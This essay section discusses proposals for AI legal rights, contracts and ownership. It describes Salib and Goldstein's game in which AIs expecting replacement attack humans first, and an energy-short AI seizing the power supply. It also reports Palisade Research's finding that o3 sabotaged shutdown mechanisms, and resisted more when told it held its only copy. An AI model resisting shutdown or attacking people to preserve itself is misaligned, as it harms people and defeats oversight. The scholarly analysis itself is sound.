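### Trade as an alternative to conflict

The most detailed argument for changing the law is that doing so would protect people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future AI systems that are about as capable as humans but have different goals. Under current law, such a system would be its developer's property. If the system shared 40% of the developer's goals, for example, the developer would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. A system that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

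Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The numbers are illustrative:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't change this, because they already expect to be shut down.

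A right not to be deleted might help. In one version of the game, humans still exploit the AIs, but treat them well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to the AIs and 3,500 to the humans. The AIs obey because fighting would get them only 1,000. But this result depends on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, there would be only 3,999 to share, which is too little to give the AIs more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. The AIs might also doubt that humans would honour such a right once it went against human interests.

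Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. It would need property rights as well as contract rights, because otherwise its developer could confiscate the payment. In the model, each side gains 3 from every deal that both sides honour, and the courts make cheating unprofitable. A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from an attack, but an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade repeatedly and will each have earned 5,001 after 1,667 deals.

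Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. It's unclear how far this evidence applies to AI systems.

Mutual attack is also a stable outcome in the model. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since trading with an attacker earns nothing. If a future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Peace therefore requires some trust, which a law might provide if each side expected the other to follow it. Salib and Goldstein give law this role later in their argument.

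They ignore the possibility that trade might end, and say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is true only up to a point. If there is a probability $q$ after each deal that no more will follow, the expected value of all the deals is

$$\frac{3}{q}$$

This exceeds 5,000 only if $q$ is below 0.06%. That allows about a 20% chance each year that trade will end if the two sides make one deal a day, but only about 0.7% if they make one a month. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within a year would need to trade very often before peace became the better choice.

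Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays Betty $300 to do them because she can earn $500 in that time. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

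The contracts in the model also work only because a court can make either side pay. To get these rights, an AI with sole control of its wallet would therefore have to give up some of that control, perhaps by keeping a deposit that a court could seize.

### Moral standing and practical needs

AI systems might also deserve rights for their own sake. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* that humans owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. If they are right, it would be wrong to treat those systems as mere equipment. But their argument does not by itself show that AI systems should own property. The law protects dogs from cruelty without letting them own anything, and an AI that could suffer might need similar protection more than it needed property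 rights.

Salib and Goldstein think that even people who worry about AI suffering should put less emphasis on moral standing. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral standing, and scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. Humans also have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, as factory farming shows. Salib and Goldstein suggest that private-law rights would help AIs anyway, because each AI could use them to pursue what was good for it. But a system that could suffer but did no useful work would get little from the right to make contracts, because it would have nothing to sell.

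*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) avoids the question of consciousness and treats personhood as a set of obligations that society assigns, including what an entity owes others and what others owe it. Different entities can have different sets of obligations. The main requirement is that the entity is "addressable", meaning that people can identify it and hold it to account.

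A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay the people it has harmed, even if its owner is abroad. A legislature could similarly make an ownerless AI agent pay for damage out of a fund, without giving it the right to vote or to go on running. This would be a sensible law, but it doesn't establish that the agent should own the fund, because a human trustee could hold the money for possible victims instead.

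### Objections to AI ownership

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed the idea in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that legislators could create such persons, but warned that people would use them to escape liability. Someone harmed by an AI might then have nobody worth suing. In 2020, the Parliament also rejected legal personality for AI systems.

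Something similar has happened with a human-run organisation, the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person, so its member governments did not owe the money, though they later paid part of it in a settlement.

A supporter of AI personality can reply that the law could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, and could hold both the AI and its deployer liable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this liability to the case of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law can punish the employee and also make Walmart pay if it was careless in hiring him. This answers much of the objection, but it also weakens the case for personality, because compulsory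 insurance already compensates victims of car accidents without the car being a legal person.

If a court deletes an agent that committed fraud, copies of it may carry on, and if they all share the same goal, the deletion may not deter them. A fine could work better because almost any goal requires resources, and Arbel and colleagues note that an agent can't run without computing power. But an agent set up to book one flight this afternoon has little use for money tomorrow, so a later fine gives it little reason to obey the law.

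**Wealth and power.** An AI owner could build wealth for longer than a person can, because it wouldn't have to retire or die. If it started with $10,000 and earned 5% a year after costs, it would have about $1.3 million after a century. Copies of a successful agent could also run thousands of businesses and pool their profits. Companies can last indefinitely too, and governments tax them and break up monopolies. Governments could do the same to AI owners, or cap their holdings, as long as they could find the assets and collect the tax.

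In Salib and Goldstein's game, the reward for attacking stays at 5,000 no matter how much the two sides have earned from trade. In reality, a richer opponent would have more to seize, so peace might not become safer as trade went on. The game also has both sides gain equally from each deal, which a real economy wouldn't guarantee. If most of the gains went to the AIs, they could eventually become strong enough to win a war with few losses.

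### Which AI would be the owner?

The law has to decide what counts as one AI before an AI can own anything. An earlier section described an agent that ended up running in both Oslo and Lima. Arbel and colleagues give a more complicated example, set in 2030. A man asks Claude to improve his home internet. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7, and sends out small Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Alexa and a mapping service called MeshBoost also take part. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

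The FBI needs to know which person was behind each action, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. Punishing or rewarding the AIs themselves would also require "thick" identity, a way to identify groups of AI systems that pursue the same goals over time.

The paper explains why goals matter by imagining identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, although their bodies are the same in both.

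It is hard to tell which case applies to copies of an AI. They may start with the same goal and get different ones from their instructions. For example, one copy of Claude might have to book a flight to Istanbul, and another to Copenhagen. An agent may also use models from several companies, or gradually replace its model, instructions and memory. Researchers can't yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, and two systems can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

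Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This may mean that some models treat a surviving copy as a continuation of themselves. But changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" made o3 resist less, so the results may reflect the wording more than any settled view of what o3 is.

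The A-corp is meant to avoid the problem by having the law count companies and leaving the AIs to decide which of them work for which company. An AI manager would hold the company's main key and give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. The manager would have a strong reason to give broad powers only to AIs that shared its goals, since others might waste the company's money. Companies that chose badly would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals.

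This seems plausible for businesses that last for years, but a badly run company could do a lot of harm before it went bankrupt. This also doesn't make any AI an owner.

### Could a key identify the owner?

Counting private keys is an unreliable way to count AI owners. Anyone can check a signature, but the number of keys depends on how somebody arranged the wallets. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. Ten copies have ten keys if each has its own wallet, but only one if they share a wallet. In the third arrangement, each copy has a private wallet and passes surplus money to another wallet that it shares with the developer, so there are at least eleven keys. The copies could have the same goals in all three cases.

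If each key counted as a person, agents would have a reason to create more keys. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. An agent with ten keys could claim to be ten depositors and insure $2.5 million at one bank. It could also run up debts under one key and move its money to another. People do similar things with companies, but registering a company takes time and money, while generating a key costs almost nothing.

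In the A-corp proposal, the key shows that an action has the company's authority, whichever copy of the AI signed it. A customer wouldn't have to know whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's. The company also couldn't escape a contract by arguing that a junior AI had exceeded its instructions, because the law would recognise only the company.

Read literally, this rule would also bind the company to anything a thief signed with a stolen key. A bank customer isn't normally responsible for a forged cheque, and an A-corp would need similar protection. But to apply that protection, a court would have to find out who had used the key, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

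Even in this proposal, the company's identity is separate from its key. Each A-corp would also have a unique registration, probably a string of letters and numbers. If somebody stole the key, the registrar could record a new one under the same registration, much as a bank issues a new card for an existing account. An agent that has only a key couldn't replace it this way because it has no registrar.
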